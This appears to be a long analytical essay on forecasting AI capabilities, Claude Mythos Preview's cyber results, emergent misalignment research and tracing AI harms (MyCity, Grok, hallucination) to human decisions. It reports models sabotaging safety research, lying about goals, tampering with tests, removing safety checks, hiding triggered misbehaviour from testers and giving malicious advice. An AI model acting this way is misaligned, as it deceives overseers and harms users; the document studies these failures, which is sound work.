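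Most of the recent forecasting work has tried to predict when abilities will appear. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the past scores of publicly available models and predicts their later accuracy. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve. Accuracy on some of the tasks levels off or falls as models grow, so no single family of curves fits them all. But the method needs earlier scores, so it can only forecast abilities that already have a test.

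Training after pretraining adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar pretraining compute can differ greatly after fine-tuning. It therefore estimates an upper boundary, roughly the best performance anyone gets from a given amount of compute. This seems more useful for safety than an average, since a developer planning safeguards needs to know how capable the next model might be.

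A developer that knows which dangerous ability to look for can test saved copies of the model during training and stop when the ability appears, even if it could not predict when that would happen. A company that failed to predict the timing therefore has an excuse for being early or late with its plans, but a poor one for having no test. These forecasts also concern only what a model can do, so a developer that gets them right may still misjudge what it tends to do. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow task leads to broad misbehaviour.

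### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at breaking into software that the company first gave it only to selected partners and open-source developers, who would use it to find and repair weaknesses. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's account of the skill's origin: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." According to the paper, they emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

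This claim is better than most because it offers a mechanism. They explain that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing vulnerabilities and exploiting them. The claim is also narrower than it may sound, because they deny that Anthropic explicitly trained for the skill but don't say that it was unanticipated. The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out other training that could have contributed to the skill, and outsiders can't check how much security material was in the training data.

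Mythos Preview was much better than Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning known weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic's researchers repeated the experiment. Only a month before the announcement, the researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better" at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

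An exploit either works or fails, so some of this could be an effect of the scoring rule. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a newer test that divides the work into 16 steps and gives credit for each. On 41 old weaknesses in Google's JavaScript engine, every model could at least trigger the fault, and Opus 4.6 got somewhat further. Mythos Preview reached the top step on 21 of the 41, and no other model reached it in the standard set-up. Partial credit therefore reveals progress that a count of finished exploits would miss, but a large gap remains between Mythos Preview and the other models. The test came out after Mythos Preview, however, and Cheng and colleagues say that when the model was released, no public test of this kind was hard enough to measure what it could do.

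The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its own tests in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported "continued improvement" on self-contained hacking challenges and "significant improvement" on a simulated attack on a company network. The simulation has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The change looks smaller when measured by the average number of steps completed, which rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies.

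AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives two earlier estimates of how quickly that length was doubling: every 8 months as of November 2025, and every 4.7 months as of February 2026. Over a year, task length would grow about 2.8 times at the slower rate and 5.9 times at the faster one, so the one-year forecast had already roughly doubled before Mythos Preview arrived.

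The new model then substantially exceeded both trends, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found something similar when it combined about fifteen cyber tests into a single index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, at a level the trend would have reached around November.

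| What the test measured | Before | With Mythos Preview | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks (AISI) | Doubling every 8 months, later revised to 4.7 | Substantially above both lines | Exceeded it |
| Exploits and other cyber skills (Epoch AI) | Steady rise since early 2025 | About 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13) | Exceeded it |
| Length of software tasks (METR's data, analysed by AISI) | Doubling every 4.2 months | Doubling every 4 months | Close to it |
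| Finding vulnerabilities (Epoch AI) | Earlier models already good | More reported, but with far more spending | Unclear |

The size of the excess is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI cannot tell from them where its limit lies. AISI also does not know whether the two models are a one-off departure from the trend or the start of a faster one. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, got five vulnerability reports from Mythos Preview, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

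A competent developer in early 2026 should have expected the next large model to have new abilities, probably including better hacking. AISI had been tracking hacking ability since 2023, and Anthropic was already measuring it in its own models. The timing and size of the jump were much harder to foresee. Even AISI's faster estimate was too low, and few people could have used it because AISI didn't describe it publicly until May. Anthropic discovered the jump by testing the model before deciding who should have access.

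## Emergent misalignment: a harmful behaviour its discoverers did not expect

In early 2025, a small group of researchers discovered by accident that after a language model is trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, it also behaves badly in situations unrelated to the training. They named this *emergent misalignment*. Before publishing, they checked whether other experts would have expected it, which makes this the best-documented case of a harmful behaviour that was emergent in the sense of being unanticipated.

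### An accidental finding

The group worked at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley led by Owain Evans, and was studying whether language models can describe habits they have picked up in fine-tuning. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiments. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of people preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The model then described its own approach as "risk-seeking", although the examples never mentioned risk. Next they tried insecure code, which has weaknesses a hacker could exploit. The resulting model gave its own code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment. The researchers wondered whether the alignment score was accurate.

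The researchers first asked for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. When they asked harmless questions, it answered that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Jan Betley, the first author, called it a "totally accidental finding". He and his colleagues published it in February 2025, and according to Nature Asia, it appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

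The training set had 6,000 examples. Each paired a routine programming request, such as a request to write a function that copies a file, with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. None of the examples mentioned enslaving humans or poisoning husbands.

After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked those eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. This is the fairer estimate, and it is still far higher than for the original GPT-4o, which almost never gave such answers.

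GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and smaller model, misbehaved less often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini misbehaved only when the question asked for code. Among open models, whose parameters anyone can download, the effect was strongest in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In an April 2025 talk, Evans, who co-wrote *Emergent Misalignment*, reported a stronger effect in OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1.

### What the controls rule out

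The first result had several possible ordinary explanations. Any fine-tuning on code might disrupt a model's behaviour, or the training might have worn down the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Betley's team therefore repeated the experiment, changing one thing at a time. The table below lists five of these controls. Evans describes the first two in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, and the blogger thezvi lists the other three in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

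| What the team changed | Result | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The answers contain secure code | No broad misalignment | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
| The user asks for insecure code for a security class | Misalignment mostly disappears | Flawed code does the damage whatever the context |
| The training teaches the model to accept harmful requests | Far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions | The model has only lost its refusals |
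| The code is insecure only when a trigger appears in the request | Misalignment only when the trigger is present | The training has damaged the model in general |
| The answers are numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 | Some misalignment | The effect is peculiar to code |

The security class is the most revealing of these. The code has the same flaws as before, but the answers now read as if a different sort of person wrote them. Someone who gives a beginner dangerous code without warning is careless or malicious, while a teacher who supplies it on request is neither. Whatever spreads to other topics seems to depend on that difference.

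A company that tested such a model without knowing the trigger would find nothing wrong, and could later say sincerely that the model had been fine at launch.

Alibaba's developers offered no comparison of this kind when they blamed reinforcement learning for their agent's cryptocurrency mining.

### Asking the experts before they knew

Before publishing, the team tested whether its results would surprise researchers who did not already know them. It showed these researchers a long list of possible findings, which mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives, and asked them to judge how surprising each would be. According to Evans's summary, which thezvi reproduces, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

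The list was a good idea, because asking directly whether insecure code might make a model praise Hitler would have given the answer away. But Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was a "little survey". Anyone who wanted to rely heavily on its results would need to know how many people took part, how the team chose them and how the participants rated the false findings.

The exercise proved useful within days. When a reader on Twitter called the result fairly straightforward, Evans replied that researchers who hadn't seen it did not expect it. The reader answered that he disagreed with those researchers, which was reasonable but not evidence that he had predicted the result himself. A company could run the same exercise before a launch by showing engineers from outside the project a list of possible failures and recording their answers.

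### Why one bad habit spreads

One early guess was that the fine-tuning had reversed the rules OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to follow. If OpenAI had trained the model both to write secure code and to discourage overdoses, training it to write insecure code might also make it encourage overdoses. thezvi doubted this, because OpenAI had presumably never trained the model to avoid the number 666, and suggested testing a model that had not yet learned any such rules. Evans later reported that the effect appeared in models before any training on human preferences.

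OpenAI's researchers offered a better explanation that June in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They began by showing that the problem extended well beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set caused more misalignment than insecure code had. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested ideas such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o with no safety training, which is further evidence against the upside-down rules.

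To see what had changed inside the model, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million components, they picked out ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made misaligned models misbehave less often.

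In their explanation, the model learns during pretraining to imitate all sorts of people, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens its tendency to imitate a villain, because doing so makes bad answers more likely. A villain's habits extend to every topic, so the model's answers about money and marriage change too. In the interview, Evans puts the same idea in terms of probability, saying that a person who sabotages Python code but is kind in every other way would be a very odd character, and that the pretraining text contains hardly any such people.

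Later work mostly fits this account. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research which found that a broadly bad model is more stable than a narrowly bad one and fits the training examples better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Increasing a single component produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. But changing the pretraining text may not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models with different pretraining. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after training on bad advice.

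If the account is right, emergent misalignment comes closer than most AI behaviour to the strict sense of emergence used in complexity science. Berti and colleagues' criteria are that a simple internal mechanism tracks the behaviour, that intervening on the mechanism changes the behaviour, and that someone who knows the mechanism's state can ignore the individual parameters. In OpenAI's tests, the activity of the toxic persona separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, and changing that activity changed the behaviour. Emergent misalignment meets the third criterion less well, because different training sets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour and no single component matched any of them.

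### From contrived data to ordinary training

Follow-up studies gradually showed that developers could not dismiss the result as a laboratory curiosity. A developer could have done so in early 2025, because no sensible company fine-tunes a product on thousands of deliberately sabotaged answers.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the simplest conditions that would produce the effect. They produced it without code or a huge model, by fine-tuning models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Wang and colleagues report that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

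Wang's team also tried more realistic data. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of the health answers it was trained on were wrong, while for code it took 75%. Flawed answers written by people caused almost no misalignment as long as the model stayed coherent. The team also examined reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. One of their models learned to tamper with the tests meant to check its code, and by the end of training it did so about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but it was more likely than an honest copy to claim that it had used tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

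Anthropic went further in November 2025 with *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. As Evans described the study to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's researchers trained a Claude model with something close to the company's standard reinforcement learning for programming, but the model could pass some of the coding tasks by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the tasks. When the researchers set it to work on the code for a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the research. When they asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted as much reward as possible, then told them that it aimed to be helpful and harmless.

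This is the result that matters most for commercial developers, because nobody had to write malicious examples and a scoring rule with a gap was enough. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the link. Misalignment rose when models started to cheat, while training runs in which they never discovered the cheat showed no such rise.

Something similar had already happened by accident. AI companies make "helpful-only" models that answer every request, however dangerous, so that staff can measure what the technology could do without safeguards. Wang's team found that OpenAI's version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. In about half of these, it recommended suicide to users who had asked about ordinary problems. Evans says that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models also had malicious tendencies, and that staff had been using them without knowing about these tendencies. The companies had chosen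 to train these models to help with harmful requests, but had not intended them to volunteer harm.

### Remedies, and what they leave behind

The quickest remedy is more training. Wang's team fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and fewer than 200 examples nearly eliminated the bad answers. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly rapid recovery that depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the experimenters had evened out the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

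A stranger remedy is *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a note that insecure code is fine here. This works for the same reason as the security class, because an author who is following instructions need not be malicious. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which it reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, although suitable prompts could bring much of it back. In *Shallow Beliefs*, it made cheating models score almost as well as models that had never cheated. Training on invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour changed the model's statements about cheating but did not protect it from misalignment.

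Evans's team has shown that a remedy can mislead the people who test it. They mixed a small number of poisonous fish recipes into a large training set of normal ones. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave sensible advice about freelancing, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Diluting the bad data had confined the misbehaviour to maritime questions, which few safety tests would cover. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that found the same pattern in three such remedies, though all three also made the remaining misbehaviour less frequent.

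### Which results held up

The largest replication is Schreiber and Goldstein's, which covers over a million answers to several tests, including a new set of 240 prompts. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They then trained twelve open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared each one with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B were reliably worse in both runs. Three more were worse in only one run, so a developer who trained any of them once might have missed the effect.

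They also saved copies of the models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late. One DeepSeek run had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the task performance and avoided the misalignment. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long and should no longer count as an unforeseen risk. That seems too confident, because a developer has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and one of their early-stopped models still behaved as badly as the fully trained version under hostile prompting.

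The low success rate applies to training on insecure code, which weaker models may not understand well enough to recognise as a betrayal of the user. Training on bad advice produces misalignment much more reliably. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively.

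Low rates of misalignment, such as 5%, prove little on their own. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only on odd aesthetic preferences. By the usual scoring method, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4% in an earlier experiment with bad code. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model trained on ordinary, harmless data also appeared misaligned under the usual method, but when the experimenters read the answers, they found several types that should not have counted as misaligned. Betley's result is convincing mainly because the same model trained on secure code did not behave that way.

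The rate also doesn't show how much models differ. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds that their susceptibility spans almost the whole scale it uses. Two of them had lost more than five percentage points of general ability, so some of their bad answers may have been incompetent rather than malicious.

### Whether anyone should have seen it coming

Some researchers think the surprise was exaggerated, and they have evidence from before 2025. Wang's team lists several precedents. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data was harmless. In 2024, Denison and colleagues showed that models trained to exploit obvious loopholes also exploited subtler ones. That same year, Joshi and colleagues found nearly the reverse of emergent misalignment: training a model on one set of true facts could make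 it more truthful about unrelated ones. They explained this by a shift towards a truthful persona. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon said in February 2025 that he was surprised by how far the effect spread, but not by the effect itself, since chatbot personas were known to come from characters in the pretraining text.

These precedents show that the effects of a narrow change in training can spread. They would have justified a general warning that fine-tuning on bad data might make a model less safe in other ways, but not a prediction that a model would refuse to explain napalm yet volunteer a way to poison a husband. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted this. One commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it and was still surprised. According to thezvi, Fraser had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably,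 which is true but is consistent with almost any outcome.

The controls can help test whether people who say they expected the result really did. As Evans pointed out at the time, a good theory should explain why a small change to the request, saying that the insecure code is for a security class, prevents the misalignment, and why training on numbers alone can cause it. Someone who finds the main result obvious but can't predict the effect of mentioning the security class is probably relying on hindsight.

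The surprise was therefore real but narrower than the headlines suggested. Suppose that in January 2025 a company had fine-tuned a chatbot on faulty code, and the chatbot had then started to help people build bombs. The company should have expected this kind of harm, because weakened refusals were already a published risk of fine-tuning. If the chatbot had instead told a bored teenager to swallow a bottle of sleeping pills, the company could fairly have said that nobody knew training on faulty code could cause this.

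### When the surprise expired

That excuse weakened as soon as Betley's team published. From February 2025, a competent developer should have known that training a model on secretly harmful answers could affect its behaviour on any topic. The questions that revealed the problem were public, as was the idea of comparing the model with a copy trained on clean data. By June, the developer should also have known that training on bad advice did more harm than training on bad code, and that wrong answers could do damage even when they were a minority of the data. OpenAI recommended checking that training data was correct, particularly near the end of training. In August, Quanta Magazine explained the problem to general readers.

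Until Anthropic's study in November 2025, a developer could reasonably believe that ordinary reinforcement learning was much less risky than training on bad answers. OpenAI's cheating models had passed the main test, although their deception was a warning. After Anthropic's study, a developer who saw a model cheating on its coding tasks had reason to look for misbehaviour outside those tasks and to fix the scoring rule that rewarded the cheating.

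Later findings can also make a harm less foreseeable. After Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, a company that fine-tuned a small model on careless code had some reason to think the danger was low. It had less excuse for not checking, because comparing its model with a clean copy would show whether that model was an exception. Researchers are now also trying to forecast the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it will score afterwards.

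Publishing an unexpected result prepares developers only for similar results. Truthful AI's own researchers again found something unexpected by accident when they trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds. It began to answer as though it were living in the nineteenth century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing the period's views about women. A developer who had read their first paper would have known to worry about training on sabotaged code, but would have had little reason to suspect a dataset of bird names.

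## Tracing a behaviour back to the decisions that produced it

The researchers at Truthful AI did not expect their model to recommend poison, but they had chosen the 6,000 examples that led it to do so. Investigators can easily miss such a decision because the usual explanations focus on the machine. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" turns scrutiny away from the human decisions in every training run, permission and deployment. Tschider's law journal article *Humans Outside the Loop* likewise finds that people are in control at every step, from selecting the data to managing the product in use.

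### Five layers of decisions

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Hilbert sorts these decisions into five layers. Layer 0 is the objective, the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. It comes first because no machine learning can start without one. Layer 1 is training and alignment, where the developer picks the data, designs the network and gives the feedback that shapes its behaviour. Layer 2 is deployment, where a company, often not the developer, chooses the audience, writes the system prompt and adds or omits safeguards. Layer 3 is the user's instructions. Layer 4 is care after release, which means watching for harm and acting on it.

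New York City offered its MyCity chatbot to people who wanted to start or run a business. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the chatbot told them that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. The article notes that nobody at City Hall wrote code for these answers and that the bad advice "emerged" from the model's own output. The advice was emergent in the sense that nobody programmed it, but an investigator still has plenty of records to examine for the decisions that produced it.

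| Layer | What people chose, in a case like MyCity | Records that show the choice | An alternative to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Whether "I don't know" earned anything in training | Reward code, instructions to human raters, the scores that decided which version to keep | A reward that takes off points for wrong answers |
| 1. Training and alignment | Which legal texts and sample answers went into the data | Data inventories, training logs, test results for saved copies | More examples of declining to answer |
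| 2. Deployment | Offering legal guidance to the public | Supplier contract, system prompt and its change history, launch approval | Showing the official text of the law, or a small trial first |
| 3. User instruction | How the user put the question | Conversation logs | The same question in neutral words |
| 4. Care after release | How soon anyone checked the answers and dealt with complaints | Complaint files, monitoring reports, dates of fixes | Switching off legal questions until the answers improve |

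It makes sense to start with Layers 2 and 3 because a system prompt takes minutes to read and the conversation log shows whether the user pushed the chatbot into its answer. The records for Layers 0 and 1 usually belong to the company that trained the model, which may have no contract with the people who were harmed. National Law Review's *Rogue AI*, an article for business leaders, advises companies to treat their safeguard protocols, monitoring systems and testing procedures as future court exhibits, and having no such documents is also a choice the company made.

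The layers are harder to separate for agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that an agent's objective may come from the developer, the user or both, and that an objective often doesn't rule out every undesirable way of reaching it. National Law Review mentions an AI system that cancelled a stranger's reservation to help its user jump a waiting list. The user presumably set the goal of getting a place, but someone else had decided that the agent could cancel bookings, and perhaps that it could do so without asking first.

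It is hard to show that a better alternative existed. Hilbert tries to do so by comparing models. On a child-safety test of "emotional grooming and manipulation", xAI's Grok 4 scored 0%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90%. He concludes that low scores reflect commercial choices rather than technical limits. That doesn't follow for older models. GPT-4o scored 8%, but the methods behind GPT-5.2's score may not have existed when OpenAI built GPT-4o. The best evidence in his figures is GPT-5.4's score of 77%, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which did better.

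Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. His central claim is that the chain of human intention behind an AI system's output varies in strength but is never broken. This seems right for current systems, but it is equally true of their correct answers. An investigator who has found a decision at every layer therefore still has to work out which of them caused a particular harm.

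### How a proxy produces behaviour nobody asked for

The decision that matters is often the choice of a proxy. Hilbert's example is an algorithm that helped decide which American patients got extra care. Its designers wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but they had it predict health-care costs. If hospitals have spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, a ranking by cost puts the Black patients lower. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. Nobody had asked for this disparity, and the algorithm may have predicted costs very well.

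In reinforcement learning the effect can build up, because the model learns from its own answers. Suppose an airline trains a support chatbot on the ratings that customers give after each chat. At first, one answer in ten happens to promise a refund that the airline won't pay. Customers don't know this yet, so they give a good rating to 60% of these answers, compared with 50% of the accurate ones. Each round of training then adjusts how often the chatbot gives each kind of answer, in proportion to its rating.

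The odds of a false promise start at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by 1.2 (60 divided by 50). After ten rounds, 41% of answers contain a false promise. After twenty, 81% do. Real training algorithms make more complicated adjustments, but small advantages can accumulate in the same way. Although no engineer wrote a rule about refunds and no customer asked for a lie, false promises became common because the airline collected ratings before customers could know whether the answer was true, when it could have asked them a week later.

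The same process also produces the surprises that developers want. DeepMind rewarded a system for points in Atari games, and in one game it learned to tunnel through a wall, a strategy nobody had taught it. Developers can try to predict which unwanted behaviours would also score well. For a chatbot that learns from users' ratings, flattery is an obvious candidate, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

### Why chatbots state falsehoods confidently

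MyCity's false legal advice is an example of *hallucination*, the usual term for plausible falsehoods from a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces much of it to a decision about how to score models' answers. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

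Kalai and colleagues separate a model's lack of knowledge from its tendency to guess. The lack of knowledge begins in pretraining. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can learn the date only if it appears in the training text. If many birthdays appear there only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The researchers use this idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, to calculate a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

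They also prove a more general result. Suppose the model's own probabilities are used to sort a set of statements, half of them valid and half errors. With small corrections, the model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on this test. Producing a valid statement in effect requires distinguishing it from invalid ones, so a model can't be much better at writing truths than at recognising them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala, had already argued that good text prediction leads to some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

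Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. A program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" never does. Developers could use later training to make a language model more like this program, but Kalai and colleagues think the way models are scored discourages them from doing so.

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average. If the test instead deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, the same guess scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, and guessing is better than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. To set the threshold at another probability *t*, the tester deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is 1 point for a threshold of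 50% and 9 points for 90%.

The table shows how this affects a whole test for a hypothetical model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess right on a fifth of the other 40.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |
| Admit ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

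A developer that chooses models by the ordinary score will prefer the one that makes 32 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking guide suggests that an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

In this example, scoring explains all 32 wrong answers, in the sense that a model with a different policy would not have given them. It doesn't explain why the model lacked the answers to 40 questions, and a better scoring rule would not supply them. A penalty for wrong answers also does little about errors the model makes with high confidence. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably because the model receives text as tokens rather than single letters. DeepSeek's R1 model spells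 the word out before answering and counts correctly, so the decision to trace in that case is the choice of model. Other falsehoods come from errors in the training text. Kalai and colleagues do not estimate each cause's share of the real error rate.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring but treats scoring as amplifying a baseline of errors from other sources. It adds that fine-tuning can sharpen a model's probabilities, making it seem more certain than it should, and that reinforcement learning from human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. If raters prefer confident answers, changing the public tests won't be enough to prevent overconfidence.

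Kalai and colleagues rely on proofs and a survey of tests, but they do not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. They propose that the whole field change its main tests, because a model that admits uncertainty would otherwise do badly on the leaderboards. But a developer sets its own training rewards and can penalise wrong answers without waiting for the public tests to change. If it declines because its model would fall in the rankings, it has accepted the resulting hallucinations as a tradeoff. Someone investigating MyCity should therefore ask the supplier how "I don't know" was scored in training, and how much the leaderboards counted when the supplier chose which version to sell.

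### Grok's written instructions

Sometimes the cause is much easier to find because somebody wrote it down. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI later apologised and gave an unusually specific explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company blamed an update that had "unexpectedly" brought back retired instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

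xAI blamed three passages in Grok's instructions, according to the part of its statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. An instruction to reflect a post's tone is obviously dangerous on a network where some posts are racist.

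None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so Grok's posts were still unprogrammed. Unlike with hallucination, an investigator can read the decision in plain English and delete it in seconds. xAI's word "unexpectedly" describes how its software updates brought back the old instructions. It doesn't show that nobody could have expected what the instructions would do. The change history would show who wrote the instructions, why xAI retired them and whether anyone tested the update that restored them.

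The explanation is also incomplete. On 5 July, before the update, Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). The retired instructions can't have caused that post if they weren't live yet. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a PolitiFact article (Czopek, 2025), reports that xAI also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

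Czopek thinks that Grok's training probably also contributed. In June, Musk had announced a rewrite of Grok and asked X users for "divisive facts". Axios reports that their suggestions included Holocaust denial. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these suggestions reached the model. xAI had published its system prompts but, as The Decoder complained, very little about its training data or alignment methods. The public could therefore check the prompts (Layer 2) much better than the training (Layer 1), which may make the prompts look more important than they were.

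### Changing one decision at a time

A plausible account of how a decision led to a harm is only a hypothesis. To test it, an investigator changes that one decision, keeps everything else the same and sees whether the behaviour goes away. xAI says it did something like this, through "multiple ablations and experiments". An *ablation* is a test that reruns a system with one part removed. For Grok, that would mean collecting the posts it had answered badly, running them through the same model with the full instructions, and then running them again with one line missing each time. xAI named the lines it blamed but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference each one made.

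The investigator first has to reproduce the behaviour and decide what will count as an instance of it. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one good reply after a change to the system is almost no evidence that the change worked. Suppose the harmful answer appeared in 5% of trials before the change. Even if the change did nothing, 20 trials would produce no harmful answers 36% of the time, while 100 trials would produce none less than 1% of the time.

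Investigators can also restore the original decision, since the behaviour should return if that decision caused it. Testing the changed system on ordinary questions is also useful, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything will stop giving bad legal advice without showing what caused it.

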